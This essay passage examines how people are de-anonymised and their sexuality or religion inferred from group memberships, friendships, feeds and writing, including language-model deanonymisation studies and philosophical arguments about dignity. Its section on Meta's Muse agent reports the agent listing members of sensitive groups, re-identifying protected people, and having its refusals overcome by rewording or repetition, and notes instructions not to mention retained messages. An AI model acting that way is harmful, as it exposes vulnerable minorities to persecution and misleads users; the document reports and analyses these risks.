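The groups people join can also identify them, even without a list of their friendships. In 2010, Wondracek, Holz and colleagues showed in *A Practical Attack to De-Anonymize Social Network Users* how any website could use group membership to work out who was visiting it. They tested the idea on Xing, a business network with eight million members, mostly in Europe.

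Each group on Xing had its own web address, and a member's browser recorded the addresses they opened. Browsers displayed visited links differently from unvisited ones, so a malicious website could include a long list of group addresses and run a script to check which ones the browser treated as visited. All popular browsers allowed this at the time. The attacker then compared the visitor's groups with membership lists collected from Xing. One group might have 5,000 members and another 3,000, but perhaps only 20 people would belong to both, and a third group could narrow these down to one.

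*History of social network use reveals your identity* describes data collected on 6,500 groups with 1.8 million members. The researchers estimated that 42% of the people who used groups, or roughly 750,000, belonged to a unique combination of groups. For 90% of group users, an attacker could narrow the possibilities to fewer than 2,912 people. Reducing 1.8 million candidates to 2,912 is a loss of about 9.3 bits, close to the figure for the Twitter network. The attack can't identify someone who has joined no groups.

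Wondracek and colleagues note that groups on social networks may concern politics, sexual orientation or medical conditions. When they do, the list of groups that identifies a visitor also reveals sensitive facts about them. The attack depended on how browsers treated visited links, but anyone who obtained the same list another way could also identify its owner, because the combination of groups would still be unique.

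### Language models and anonymous writing

All these attacks rely on structured data, such as links or lists of groups. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) instead uses language models to identify people from text. The method needs no network of links, although a person's posts may mention people they know.

The program works in four steps. First, a language model reads what someone has written and summarises the details that might identify them, such as their profession, city and interests. The program then turns each summary into an embedding and finds the candidates whose embeddings are most similar. Next, a model compares these candidates more carefully and either picks one or makes no guess. Finally, the program ranks its guesses by confidence, so the attacker can decide how sure to be before naming anyone.

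In one test, the researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. They had removed names and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. When they set the program so that 99% of its matches were right, it found 45.1% of the people. An older technique, which compared attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages, found 0.1%.

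They also split Reddit users' comments into earlier and later parts, at least a year apart, and tried to match 5,000 of the earlier parts to 10,000 later ones. The language models matched about a third, again with 99% of matches right. For comparison, the researchers tried matching users by the forums they had commented in, a method similar to the one Wondracek and colleagues used on Xing. This matched almost nobody, even when they allowed 10% of matches to be wrong. The method may have worked better on Xing because the attacker compared a visitor's recent browsing with current membership lists, whereas the Reddit users had at least a year to move to other forums.

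People who reveal more are easier to re-identify. Among users who discussed films in different Reddit forums, the program identified 3.1% of those who mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who mentioned ten or more.

Lermen and colleagues also tried to identify scientists from interview transcripts that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. They gave information about 33 scientists who had discussed their past research to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent identified nine of them, as far as the researchers could judge by hand, and got two wrong. The team's searches for Hacker News and Reddit users cost between $1 and $4 per profile.

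The press reports of December 2026 concern a newer paper, *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), which comes largely from the Swiss university ETH Zurich and shares several authors with the earlier work. The researchers built an agent that compiles a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query online. Besides using text people have written about themselves, the agent searches the web, guesses the addresses of hidden parts of websites, and infers time zones from the timestamps on computer code. These methods use scattered clues and do not match one whole network of links to another.

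The agent starts with a known person, so much of what it does is attribute disclosure. But it can also link that person to their anonymous accounts, and 爱范儿's *AI 已经能「开盒」所有人* (2026), a Chinese press report, says it did so for one volunteer. In a comparison on seven volunteers, three professional investigators correctly answered 55% of 88 questions, at an average cost of $284. The agent matched their accuracy for $16 and reached 78% for $70. The investigators worked only online and could not interview anyone or visit places, as they might in an ordinary case.

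The agent profiled about 140 people, 89 of whom read their dossiers in full. These readers rated the dossiers 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy on average, but 97% found at least one mistake. In one case, a family had made a Facebook account for its cat, and the agent identified the cat as the volunteer's sister. 爱范儿 reports that volunteers thought 13% of the false statements they assessed could cause serious harm. A false claim about someone's religion or sexuality would be easy to believe among pages of accurate detail.

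### What the second data source has to contain

An attacker needs a second source that contains names and describes some of the same people. Fu and colleagues' theoretical work simplifies the matching by assuming that both networks contain exactly the same people and that links go missing at random. Nilizadeh and colleagues ran simulations on real networks. Two actual platforms may differ in ways that make matching harder, because people join them for different reasons and add different friends.

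Narayanan and Shmatikov used two real platforms, Twitter and Flickr, and the overlap was small. Among users who gave their names, 24% of the names on Twitter also appeared on Flickr, and only 5% of those on Flickr appeared on Twitter. Some of the shared names will have belonged to different people. But they took their 150 seeds from the list of correct matches they had prepared to check their results, whereas a real attacker would have to find the seeds first. The people on that list also used similar names on both sites, so they may have been easier to match than people who keep their accounts apart.

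The tests with language models have a similar weakness. The Hacker News users had published links to their own LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably not trying very hard to stay anonymous. In most of the tests, the right person was also certain to be among the candidates. Lermen and colleagues relaxed this second assumption in the Reddit experiment. They estimated that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match among the candidates, the method would identify about 9% of the users who had one, and 90% of the matches it made would be correct.

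Governments, advertising companies and app developers often already hold data they could use to re-identify people, and others can collect it from public pages. How useful the data is depends on what the person has shared on both platforms. If a man is openly gay on one platform but not on the other, and has different friends on each, an attacker has few shared connections to match. But if he mentions the same unusual job and small town on both, a language model may be able to connect the accounts anyway.

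## What has been observed on real platforms: incidents, audits and interviews

The experiments so far inferred private facts from links, group lists or writing, but on real platforms such facts have also come out with little inference. In autumn 2011 the president of the Queer Chorus at the University of Texas at Austin added two members, Bobbi Duncan and Taylor McCormick, to the choir's Facebook discussion group. According to EDGE Media Network's *HomoTech*, Facebook then automatically notified the students' friends on the site that the two had joined.

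St. Amand's *2 Texas College Students Outed by Facebook Loophole* reports that both students had taken steps to hide their sexual orientation on Facebook, and that the president didn't realise adding them to the group would reveal it. According to PinkNews' *Facebook accidentally outed users to their parents through group permissions loophole* (2012), their precautions failed because being in the group overrode their privacy settings. Duncan told the Wall Street Journal, which first reported the story in October 2012, that she "felt like someone had hit me in the stomach with a bat".

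A declared Facebook group whose name mentioned queer people exposed Duncan and McCormick. In Zheleva and Getoor's simulation, users could protect themselves by staying out of revealing groups, but Duncan and McCormick did not have that choice because someone else added them. Anyone who makes a Bluesky starter pack can likewise add other people to a revealing list.

The president meant no harm, but a friend who misunderstands the site can undo even carefully chosen settings. The consequences can be severe. EDGE Media Network describes another Facebook user, Higgins, whose relationship with his family fell apart around the time of the Wall Street Journal's report, after an ultimatum to walk away from either "that life" or the family. Journalists usually learn of such cases only when those involved are willing to talk, so the published cases are a poor guide to how many have occurred.

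### Police on dating apps

Police in Egypt use dating apps to entrap and arrest gay people, according to the human rights website OpenGlobalRights. Privacy Guides' *The Importance of Data Privacy For The Queer Community* describes the same tactic in countries that criminalise homosexuality, and adds that homophobic members of the public use it to attack people.

The exposure here comes from people using a dating app and answering a stranger who turns out to be a police officer. The officer gets the person's own messages without needing a list of friends or an algorithm for finding communities. Those messages are much stronger evidence than a guess based on the person's friends.

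The harm from a wrong guess depends on where a person lives. OpenGlobalRights reports that Uganda prescribes the death penalty for what its law calls "aggravated homosexuality" and life imprisonment for same-sex relationships. If a program mistakes a straight man with many gay friends for a gay man, the error might embarrass him in one country and lead to his imprisonment in another. OpenGlobalRights worries that governments will adopt programs said to recognise gay people from photographs, which would also endanger people who are not gay. It gives no example of a government that has adopted one.

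In several sub-Saharan countries, where meeting in person is often unsafe, queer people have developed their own vocabulary and signals online. These help them recognise one another, but a hostile observer who learns them could use them to identify members too. Kumar and colleagues found that Bluesky users who share a starter pack tend to use similar words, so an observer may be able to identify a group's members from their language even if they hide their connections.

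Avoiding dating apps would remove some of the danger, but Privacy Guides points out that young people and people in rural areas may have few other places to find support. It also reports that dating apps have leaked intimate photos, locations, health data and private messages, so users can lose control of this information without any police involvement. Neither article gives figures for entrapment or explains how police choose their targets, so it's hard to say whether officers wait for people on the apps or already suspect them for some other reason, such as who they associate with.

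### Advertisements that give people away

Advertising can expose people to anyone who sees their screen. Facebook and most other commercial platforms track people's browsing on other websites, build a profile from it and choose advertisements to match. Privacy Guides says that rainbow-themed advertisements on Facebook have outed people in this way. For example, a teenager who reads about coming out on another site might see an advertisement for Pride clothing on Facebook while a parent is looking over their shoulder. This could happen even if the teenager had no queer friends on the platform, because the advertisement is based on browsing.

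The NYU Privacy Research Group drew attention to an Ars Technica article about researchers who found that Facebook might inadvertently be outing gay users to its advertisers.

An advertiser could learn that a particular person is probably gay even if the platform never gives it a list of names. Suppose a college pays to show an advertisement for nursing courses only to men whom the platform classifies as gay. The advertisement doesn't mention sexuality. When a man clicks on it and fills in a form, he gives the college his name, and the college can tell from its own choice of audience that he is probably gay. He has no way of knowing that he revealed this. The college learns the same thing whether the platform classified him by what he wrote on his profile, by his browsing or by his friends.

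An auditor can look for this kind of targeting by creating pairs of accounts that differ in only one attribute and comparing the advertisements they receive. If only the accounts of gay men receive the nursing advertisement, the platform must be using that attribute or a close proxy for it. The auditor would still not know whether the advertiser had matched any clicks with names, or how it used any matches, so an audit can reveal a risk to millions of users without identifying anyone who was harmed.

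### Asking an AI agent for the members of a group

In September 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched a personal AI agent called Muse. It can send emails, book trips and buy things for a user, and search posts on Meta's platforms. Journalists at the news outlet Hunterbrook spent two days asking it to find members of sensitive groups. *Цукерберг собрал идеальный комбайн для деанона, назвав новинку умным помощником* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, describes their results.

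The journalists asked Muse to find undocumented immigrants, transgender teachers at public schools, Iranian dissidents and women who had written about ordering abortion pills in states that ban them. They also asked for poll workers, immigration agents, serving sailors, protesters, and supporters of Israel and of the Palestinians. Muse returned 10 to 100 accounts for each request. It used posts, comments, profile descriptions, videos, and current and former usernames on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and sometimes searched the wider web for a person's full name or employer.

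Muse sometimes refused, on the grounds that a list could lead to profiling or harassment. Slightly rewording the request usually overcame the refusal, and in several tests the journalists only had to repeat the request in the same conversation. Muse also suggested further ways to find people in the group they were looking for. Meta's rules forbid using its AI services for surveillance or to violate anyone's privacy.

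Paleka and colleagues' agent needs a known person to start from. The Hunterbrook journalists started with a category and received a list of people without having to know any members in advance, which is closer to what someone targeting a whole minority would need.

Antipov describes Muse finding people mainly through what they and others had written, and doesn't mention it using friendship links or detecting communities. Many of the people on the lists had presumably published the relevant fact themselves. But a woman who mentions abortion pills in a reply to a friend may reasonably expect few strangers to read it. Finding all such replies by hand would take a long time, and Antipov argues that the main problem is that Muse collects and combines these scattered details automatically. Other companies' assistants can't easily do the same, because Meta doesn't offer outsiders a general tool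 for searching posts.

Muse also re-identified people. In one case it named someone whose identity news organisations had withheld for fear of persecution. In another it linked several pseudonymous accounts to a single owner. It also matched a private Instagram profile to a real person by combining the username with information from the open web. Making a profile private hides its posts, but a distinctive username that the owner has used elsewhere can still identify them.

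The number of accounts on a list doesn't indicate how many belong to members of the group. For example, a teacher who isn't transgender but often posts in support of transgender pupils could end up on a list of transgender teachers. The tests establish that, for at least two days, an ordinary user with no special skills could get such lists by asking Muse. They don't show whether anyone has used Muse to harass people.

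### Dossiers on people who never signed up

Muse also keeps notes on its users' friends, drawn from contacts and messages. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (Harry Booth, TIME, October 2026) analysed Muse's internal instructions, which users can open through its file browser. Every hour, Muse updates pages about its user and the people who appear in the user's chats, messages and emails. The pages record how the user met each person, what interests they share, what they have argued about, and the "tensions and alliances" within the group. They include people who have never used Muse, which had about four million users when the article was published. A Meta spokesperson did not dispute these findings and said Muse remembers what users choose to share, including information about others, so that it can be helpful.

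Such notes contain far more than a list of links. In the Facebook and Friendster experiments, researchers knew that two people were friends but not why. Suppose Maria has never used Muse, but a friend from her lesbian choir has given it access to her own email. If the friend's Muse records how the two women met, that note may reveal more about Maria than a network of unexplained friendships.

Even an ordinary detail can point to a sensitive attribute. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives an example of a helpful memory in which Muse recalls friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner party invitations. A note that a guest eats only halal or kosher food would strongly suggest the guest's religion, though a note about avoiding pork would be weaker evidence, since people also avoid it for other reasons. TIME gives no example of a page that records someone's religion or sexual orientation,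 so it's unclear how often Muse records such details.

The protections mostly cover the user. Each user's Muse runs on a separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud, which other users' agents cannot access, and Meta says it doesn't share the data with its advertising system. Users can read the files and tell Muse to forget something. A friend who has never signed up can do neither, and may not know the page exists. Even after Muse forgets a fact, the message in which the user shared it may remain in the chat, and the instructions tell Muse not to point this out.

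Meta collects general lessons from these machines, such as when a reminder is most likely to work, after the agents remove names and other identifying details. A lesson about reminder timing contains no pattern of links, so an attack like Narayanan and Shmatikov's would not apply to it. The pages themselves would be much more dangerous if someone obtained them. Combining many users' pages would produce a large social network, with explanations for many of the links, and an analyst could divide that network into communities. TIME does not report that Meta has done this. Meta said it planned to offer encryption that would prevent even the company from reading a user's Muse data, but the option was not yet available in October.

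Separate machines also protect people only if they stay isolated from each other. According to Antipov, an outside researcher found a flaw in September that could have given an attacker access to another user's machine, including its emails and files. In November, MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) reported that Montana's attorney general was leading a multi-state investigation, after reports that Muse had profiled users and shown some of them other people's bank balances. If one user's private data can reach another user, the notes about friends might too.

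### Feeds that seem to recognise people

Many people say that TikTok recognised their sexuality before they did. Justin Ellis of the University of Newcastle in Australia and colleagues heard this from several of the 20 LGBTQ+ adults they interviewed, who were aged 18 to 60 and lived in two Australian metropolitan areas. The researchers coined the term "algorithmic outing" for this experience, which their paper *‘Outed’ by the algorithm* (2026) describes as a platform inferring someone's LGBTQ+ identity and revealing it through the content it recommends.

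The platform makes this inference mainly from behaviour. It tracks which videos a person likes, which accounts they follow and how long they linger on a post, then shows them similar videos. Following an account creates a link, so the network plays some part. But a person who follows nobody and has no friends on the platform could still get a feed full of queer videos by watching the first few to the end.

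Some participants found this validating, others confronting or frightening. Several used TikTok and similar platforms to explore their identity in private. The Advocate's *The first one to know you're gay?* (2026) describes a 25-year-old lesbian from Newcastle who said that browsing from a profile without her name or other identifying details helped her explore her identity. Another participant said that being anonymous online was "really helpful" while working out whether they were queer.

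A feed that only its user sees doesn't out anyone in the usual sense, although the platform now holds a guess about the user. The danger increases in what the researchers call hybrid spaces, such as buses, cafés and workplaces, where people are online and in company at the same time. The algorithm doesn't account for who is nearby. A colleague who glances at the screen may draw a conclusion about the user, which may be wrong, since straight people watch queer videos too. Participants asked for clearer ways to give consent and a quick way to leave sensitive content when they feel unsafe.

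Meanwhile, they protected themselves with privacy settings, separate accounts, and reading without posting. The Muse tests suggest that these defences are not equally strong. Muse linked several pseudonymous accounts to one owner, so a second account may offer less protection than its owner expects, especially if the username resembles an old one. Someone who never posts or comments leaves much less for such an agent to find, but also can't ask for advice or make friends.

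Stories of being recognised by a feed can make its algorithm seem more accurate than it is. Suppose a feed shows a few queer videos to 1,000 people who think of themselves as straight. Fifty linger on the videos, are shown more and later come out. The other 950 scroll past and forget them. All fifty could honestly say that the feed recognised them first, even though its guess was right for only 5% of the people shown the videos. The people it was wrong about have no coming-out story to tell, so researchers and journalists are less likely to hear from them.

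The fifty also supplied the clue themselves by lingering on videos. Heggestad argues in *Coming Out through Algorithms* that popular accounts with titles such as "TikTok Made Me Gay" emphasise the technology and leave out much else that was involved. A person may also have had a crush, read a novel or talked to a queer friend in the same month. A writer for Xtra Magazine who has studied digital culture for years had a more ordinary experience. Her feed offered videos about "soft butch lesbians", which suited her only "in an aspirational sense", and she concluded that the algorithm still had a lot to learn. But she found many users who were glad of what it had helped them discover.

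A sociologist would want to know whether the feed detected a person's sexuality, influenced how they came to describe it, or was just something they watched while they worked it out. Researchers can't easily distinguish these possibilities through interviews, because people remember their earlier behaviour in light of what they now know. Someone worried about exposure may not need the answer, because once the feed is full of queer videos, a parent who picks up the phone will see them whatever the explanation.

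Queer people also have to manage the difference between their lives online and offline. Purpur (2023), in *I Love You Just the Gay You Are*, interviewed 15 queer people aged 18 to 24, nearly all from the United States. She notes that the two environments differ partly because a person's sexual orientation isn't equally visible in both. A student might be open about being gay to strangers on TikTok and say nothing at home, which works only as long as the two audiences stay separate. The Queer Chorus group on Facebook brought such audiences together, and the same can happen when someone on a bus sees the student's phone screen.

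### How common exposure is

Twenty interviews are too few to estimate how many people a feed has outed. If "several" participants means five, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%, even if the researchers had drawn the 20 at random from all LGBTQ+ adults in the two cities. People who agree to an in-depth interview about their life online are also unlikely to be a random sample. The interviews are much better evidence of what the experience is like and how people respond to it. Myles, Duguay and Flores Echaiz wrote in *Mapping the social implications of platform algorithms for LGBTQ+ communities* that these effects remained largely unexplored.

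*Almost half of LGBTQ+ teens face online blackmail* (Wetherill, 2026) reports that 47% of LGBTQ+ people aged 13 to 19 in one study had experienced online blackmail, and that many cases involved a threat to out them. This suggests that many young people have a sexual orientation or gender identity that somebody else could use against them. The figure doesn't show how often algorithms are responsible, because a blackmailer may have learned the secret from the victim's own messages, a photo or a mutual friend. A survey would have to ask victims how the blackmailer knew, and many wouldn't be able to say.

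Exposure through detected communities would be especially hard to count. Duncan found out what Facebook had done because her friends received a notification. If an employer, an advertiser or a police force divided a network into communities and labelled one of them, its members would not be notified. Someone might lose a job offer and never suspect that their friendships were the reason. People can be unaware of a label even when it is in an official file. Privacy Guides describes a 78-year-old woman in England who learned in 2024 that she had had a criminal record for 56 years for being a lesbian in the armed forces when that was illegal.

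The incidents that become public are therefore mostly ones that someone could see, such as a notification, an arrest or an advertisement on a screen. None of the cases here is known to have begun with community detection, but this is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because the people affected would seldom find out. Estimating how common they are would require records from the organisations that make the inferences, including whom they labelled and what they did next. A survey of the public would miss many of those affected, and people who have told nobody about their sexuality or religion have good reason not to disclose it in a survey.

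## Arguments that an inferred category offends dignity

If an organisation labelled a community and did nothing with the label, nobody would lose a job or a friend, but many members would still object if they found out. An argument about dignity has to explain that objection without appealing to what the organisation might do next. The risk of misuse is a good reason not to make such a list, but the organisation could try to address that risk with better security and stricter rules, which would not satisfy a man who says that his sexuality was none of its business.

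### A label that nobody acts on

Philosophers have debated a simpler case, in which one person only believes something about another. Basu argues in *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other* that a belief can wrong someone even if it is true and has no effects. She imagines a racist hermit who finds a photograph of a man called Sanjeev in some rubbish and concludes that Sanjeev smells of curry. The belief is true, because Sanjeev has just made curry, and he will never learn of it. Basu holds that the hermit wrongs him anyway, much as an affair wrongs a partner who never discovers it.

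Bad reasoning might be all that is wrong with the hermit's belief, but Basu also gives the example of Sherlock Holmes, who reasons well. In a 1985 film, he works out from a callus, a medical book and a custard stain that the young Watson writes a lot, has a doctor for a father and likes custard tarts. Watson takes offence even though Holmes is right. To explain why, Basu draws on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who contrasted being involved with people, and so caring what they think of us, with observing them from outside. Holmes, she writes, observes everyone "as objects to be studied, predicted, and managed". The same description fits an analyst who divides a platform's users into clusters and looks for the cluster of gay users.

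Holmes also says his conclusions out loud, though, and Watson may mind that. Everybody draws conclusions from what they see. Someone who notices a colleague with ash on her forehead on Ash Wednesday will think she is a Christian, and could hardly avoid thinking it. Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, explain why it is puzzling that a belief could wrong anyone. Whether a belief would hurt someone has no bearing on whether it is true, so the hurt seems the wrong kind of reason to give the belief up. And if the evidence doesn't support the belief, that is reason enough to drop it, and no moral reason is needed.

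Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, deny that a belief ever wrongs anyone in itself. In one of their examples, a recovering drinker comes home from a reception smelling of wine that someone else spilled on him. His partner concludes that he is drinking again, and he feels she owes him an apology for the belief. Some philosophers defend his complaint by saying that a belief needs stronger evidence when the moral stakes are high. Enoch and Spectre reply with a version in which the partner never quite believes he is drinking, but her confidence that he is rises from 10% to 80%. He would feel almost as hurt, and a higher standard for belief can't explain why, because she hasn't formed the belief. She has only responded to relevant evidence, and it's hard to see why morality should forbid that.

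Their version is closer to what a network analysis produces. In the earlier example, learning that someone belonged to a community of 400 raised the chance that she belonged to the minority from 5% to 60%. An analyst could report that figure without believing anything about any particular member, and if Enoch and Spectre are right, the figure itself wrongs nobody.

People can object to inferred categories without winning this argument, because they can object to the actions that produced the figure. Somebody had to collect the friendship lists, pick out the users who were already open about themselves, run the program and save the result. Enoch and Spectre agree that moral duties can apply to actions surrounding a belief, including how people gather evidence. If a man sees his neighbour coming out of a mosque and assumes that he is a Muslim, he has done nothing wrong, since people constantly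 draw conclusions from what they see. That doesn't excuse him if he spends a month following everyone on his street to find out who goes to one, even if he tells nobody.

### Who gets to say

Coming out often happens in stages. A woman might tell her sister this year and her parents after she moves out. An accurate inference takes away her choice of whom to tell and when, even if the person who makes it is friendly. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (Tomasev, McKee and colleagues, 2021) treats both outing people and attempting to infer their sexual orientation from other data as ethical problems, because the person has not consented to either.

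In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) compare three ways an organisation can fill in a missing characteristic: asking people, having someone judge from their photographs or writing, or predicting it statistically. Andrus and Villeneuve consider asking the least risky for privacy, because people know the record exists and have some control over it. Judging and predicting let the organisation categorise people who have had no say and may never find out.

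One reply is that the information came from other people, who were free to share it. The openly lesbian women in Maria's community have every right to be open. Andrus and Villeneuve borrow the term "privacy dependencies" for situations like hers, where one person's privacy depends on what similar people reveal. Maria's friends aren't to blame, but that doesn't excuse the analyst, who used their openness for a purpose they never had in mind. Maria can do little about it except drop her friends. Some people may do that, or avoid making such friends in the first place. A student who isn't out might turn down a friend request from a queer classmate because she knows the platform makes inferences from friendships.

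People can also object to an outsider presuming to decide what they are. Andrus and Villeneuve warn that this can change how people see themselves, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called the "looping effect". Someone who learns which habits make a system classify people as queer may begin to see their own habits as signs that they are queer, or adopt new ones to get the label they want. Andrus and Villeneuve consider this a greater concern on platforms that tailor recommendations closely, such as YouTube and TikTok, than in a survey that only measures unequal treatment.

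How a person appears to others matters for some purposes. An employer who discriminates by race acts on the race he thinks an applicant is, which may differ from what the applicant would say. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that a study relying only on people's own descriptions would miss some of this discrimination, so recording how others see a person can be legitimate. But "strangers usually take him for white" is a different statement from "he is white", and "many of her friends are openly gay" is a different statement from "she is gay". A platform that has only a list of friends can support the statement about her friends, and the complaint about dignity begins when it records that she is gay.

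### Identities that are hard to pin down

Tomasev and colleagues write that data on sexual orientation and gender identity are often missing, sometimes because the people collecting the data didn't think to ask and sometimes because asking would be dangerous or illegal. They also argue that some characteristics are "fundamentally unmeasurable", because sexuality and gender are partly cultural and can change over time and between settings. Andrus and Villeneuve add that no test exists for being queer or non-binary.

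This argument is hard to reconcile with the one about outing, because an algorithm can't reveal a person's sexuality if there is no fact about it to reveal. The conflict is easier to resolve if the two arguments apply to different people. An accurate inference exposes something true about a man who has known for ten years that he is gay. If a seventeen-year-old is still unsure, there is no settled fact to expose, and labeling them presents the question as settled. An analyst who sees both people in the same cluster can't tell them apart.

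Race can be just as hard to record as a single fixed value. Schaefer, Villalta and colleagues (2024), in *Some Birds Have Mixed Feathers*, note that American research on whether friends tend to share a race had yet to meaningfully include multiracial people. Andrus and Villeneuve recommend that organisations collecting data over a long period at least let people update their details. Covert inference prevents this because people can't update a record they don't know about.

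Tomasev and colleagues also worry about how such predictions affect people's beliefs. In 2017, Stanford researchers trained a model on 35,326 photographs of faces to guess sexual orientation, and reported high accuracy. Critics have since identified serious flaws in the study. Even a sound version could lead people to think that facial features make someone gay, when appearance is at most an imperfect correlate of sexual orientation. Friendships are also an imperfect correlate, and they don't determine a person's orientation either.

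An analyst can use a correlate without confusing it with the trait itself. A doctor who considers a patient's age when estimating the risk of a stroke doesn't think that being old is the same as having one, and a careful analyst could treat friendships the same way. But this caution is easily lost. If half the entries in a database column headed "orientation" come from what users said and half from their network clusters, the next person to open it won't see which are which.

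### Assuming that like connects with like

Inference from friends usually relies on homophily, and the media scholar Wendy Chun objects to how researchers use that idea. In *Queerying Homophily*, Chun (2018) argues that network analysis treats race and gender as "immutable" and love as naturally love of the same. The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton coined the word "homophily" in a 1954 essay on friendship in housing projects. *Homophily* (Kurgan, Brawley and colleagues, 2019) recounts that they called whether birds of a feather flock together a "familiar and egregiously misleading question".

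According to Chun's chapter in *Pattern Discrimination*, Lazarsfeld and Merton asked whether friends tend to be similar, but later researchers assumed it. Lazarsfeld and Merton found friendships between people with different values as well as between people with the same ones. Their analysis of values left out the black residents of a racially mixed housing project in Pennsylvania because all of them counted as "liberal". A standard review from 2001 lists causes of homophily such as geography, family and workplaces, but Chun observes that it leaves out racism and discrimination.

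She makes a similar complaint about a model that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. In this model, two kinds of household live on a grid, and a household moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. The grid tends to end up segregated even when every household would be content to be in a minority. Easley and Kleinberg's textbook on networks uses the model to show how segregation can arise without anyone intending it. The model starts from a random grid, but in American cities, government programmes helped white families buy homes in new developments and made it almost impossible for black families to buy in certain neighbourhoods. Schelling acknowledged that he was leaving out organised action and economic segregation.

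A cluster of gay men in a social network might exist because the men enjoy one another's company, or because their old friends stopped speaking to them. The list of links looks the same in both cases. If an analyst attributes the cluster to homophily, men who were shut out appear to have chosen to keep to themselves.

Chun also argues that these systems help create the patterns they are said to find. By showing people the friends of their friends, Facebook makes them more likely to connect, and the new links make the cluster denser. Chicago police used social ties, among other things, to list the people most likely to kill or be killed. Homicides did not fall, but people on the list were 2.88 times as likely as comparable people to be arrested for a shooting. The list may have drawn police attention to them, in which case the arrests are poor evidence that the right people were on it.

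Chun's argument works better against explanations than against predictions. A guess can be accurate whatever produced the links between people, as with the Belgian phone calls, and a better theory of friendship wouldn't protect a gay man from the police. But the cause of those links does affect whether a label describes people fairly. Chun cites a study of 1,640 college students on Facebook, in which Andreas Wimmer and Kevin Lewis found that other factors usually explained what looked like racial homophily. Much of the "Asian" pattern came from South Asian students befriending other South Asians and Chinese students befriending other Chinese. An analyst could label all of them "Asian", correctly by census standards, and still miss the communities that the students themselves would have recognised.

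### Converts, leavers and friends of a congregation

Tomasev and colleagues suggest that lessons from queer communities also apply to religion. Religion raises the same issues of disclosure and control, but friendships are an especially unreliable sign of someone's religion because people often keep their friends after they stop believing.

A cluster of 400 people around a strict church might contain 320 members, 50 people who have left the faith and 30 who never belonged, such as members' spouses or the hired organist. Labelling everyone a member would be right 80% of the time, but it would be wrong about everyone who had left or never belonged. A woman who left at thirty may still have her parents, her brothers and most of her school friends in the church, so her links strongly suggest that she is a member. Calling her one disregards her decision to leave, which may have been the hardest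 of her life.

An accurate label could be worse than a wrong one for someone who has secretly left her religion. Some families cut off relatives who leave the faith, and some countries punish people for leaving. An analyst with two copies of a social network, taken a few years apart, could look for people who had fewer ties to their congregation in the later copy. Some would have moved house, but others would have stopped believing and told nobody.

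A woman who has recently become a Muslim may still have mostly Christian friends, so an analyst would probably take her for a Christian. If she hasn't told her family, the mistake protects her for the moment. As she makes friends at the mosque, her links may reveal the conversion before she is ready to announce it.

The organist, by contrast, has nothing to disclose. He might not care if someone takes him for a believer, but if the church belongs to a persecuted minority, the mistake could put him in danger. He could protect himself only by spending less time with his friends there or by insisting that he isn't one of them. A decent person may find it humiliating to have to say that.

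Religion also complicates the idea that each person has the final say about what they are. The Catholic Church still counts people it has baptised as Catholic, whatever they now believe, and under Orthodox Jewish law the child of a Jewish mother is Jewish. A woman who has stopped believing may disagree with her parish priest about whether she is still a Catholic. Both have some claim to an opinion, but a stranger who infers her religion from a list of her friends does not.

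Andrus and Villeneuve favour letting groups define themselves, citing Indigenous tribes that collected their own data and rejected "blood quantum", a rule imposed from outside that bases membership on a person's share of tribal ancestry. This is clearly better than letting an outsider define the group. But for someone who has left a strict faith, the group's definition may be what they wanted to get away from, so a community's right to describe itself isn't enough to determine who belongs to it.

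### When the label is right and when it is wrong

Andrus and Villeneuve distinguish two ways a label can misdescribe a person. A system may put someone in the wrong category when the right one was available, as when it lists a bisexual man as gay. It may also have no category that fits, as when a non-binary person has to be listed as male or female. More accurate predictions would help the bisexual man but not the non-binary person.

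More accurate predictions can also make exposure worse. In the earlier community of 400, 240 people belonged to the minority and 160 did not. Suppose a better algorithm returned a different 400, of whom 360 belonged. False labels would fall from 160 to 40, but correct ones would rise from 240 to 360, which would be worse for people who had kept their membership private. A company therefore can't answer the complaint about dignity by showing that its labels are accurate.

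The remedies for false and accurate labels also differ. An organisation can correct a false label, but the person may have to give up some privacy to get the correction. A straight man labelled as gay may have to discuss his sexuality with strangers, and a woman labelled as a member of a church she has left may have to tell them that she left. An organisation can delete an accurate label, but people who have already seen it will remember it.

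The argument also depends on what a person objects to. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu describes a waiter who cites studies showing that black diners tip less on average, and who therefore expects a black customer to tip badly. She thinks this belief wrongs the customer even if the statistics are sound. The belief is insulting because tipping badly is a fault. Being gay or Catholic is not a fault, so someone who objects to a correct label of that kind needs a different argument, such as the loss of control over who knows. A man who is angry only because somebody might think he is gay may be showing prejudice.

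Basu holds that a belief can wrong someone even if it is not unflattering. On her view, it can be wrong to ignore how someone sees themselves and go by what one expects of their race, gender or sexual orientation. She thinks such mistakes are worse for members of oppressed groups, who depend more on other people for recognition. A white man mistaken for staff at a Beyoncé concert can usually shrug it off, but for a black academic at a conference dinner, the same mistake may be the latest of many.

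### Harm to a cluster without names

The arguments so far concern what an inference does to a particular person. Floridi's *Open Data, Data Protection, and Group Privacy* criticizes debates about data protection for considering only individual privacy. If a phone company removed every name from its records and released them, an analyst might find a cluster of customers who gather at the same building every Friday and conclude that they are a religious minority at prayer. The analyst wouldn't know who any of them were, but anyone who wanted to attack them would know where and when to go.

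Something similar has already happened with location data. Andrus and Villeneuve report that the US immigration agency ICE bought mobile phone data and used it to model how undocumented immigrants move. They conclude that knowing the status of some people can make it possible to watch a much larger group.

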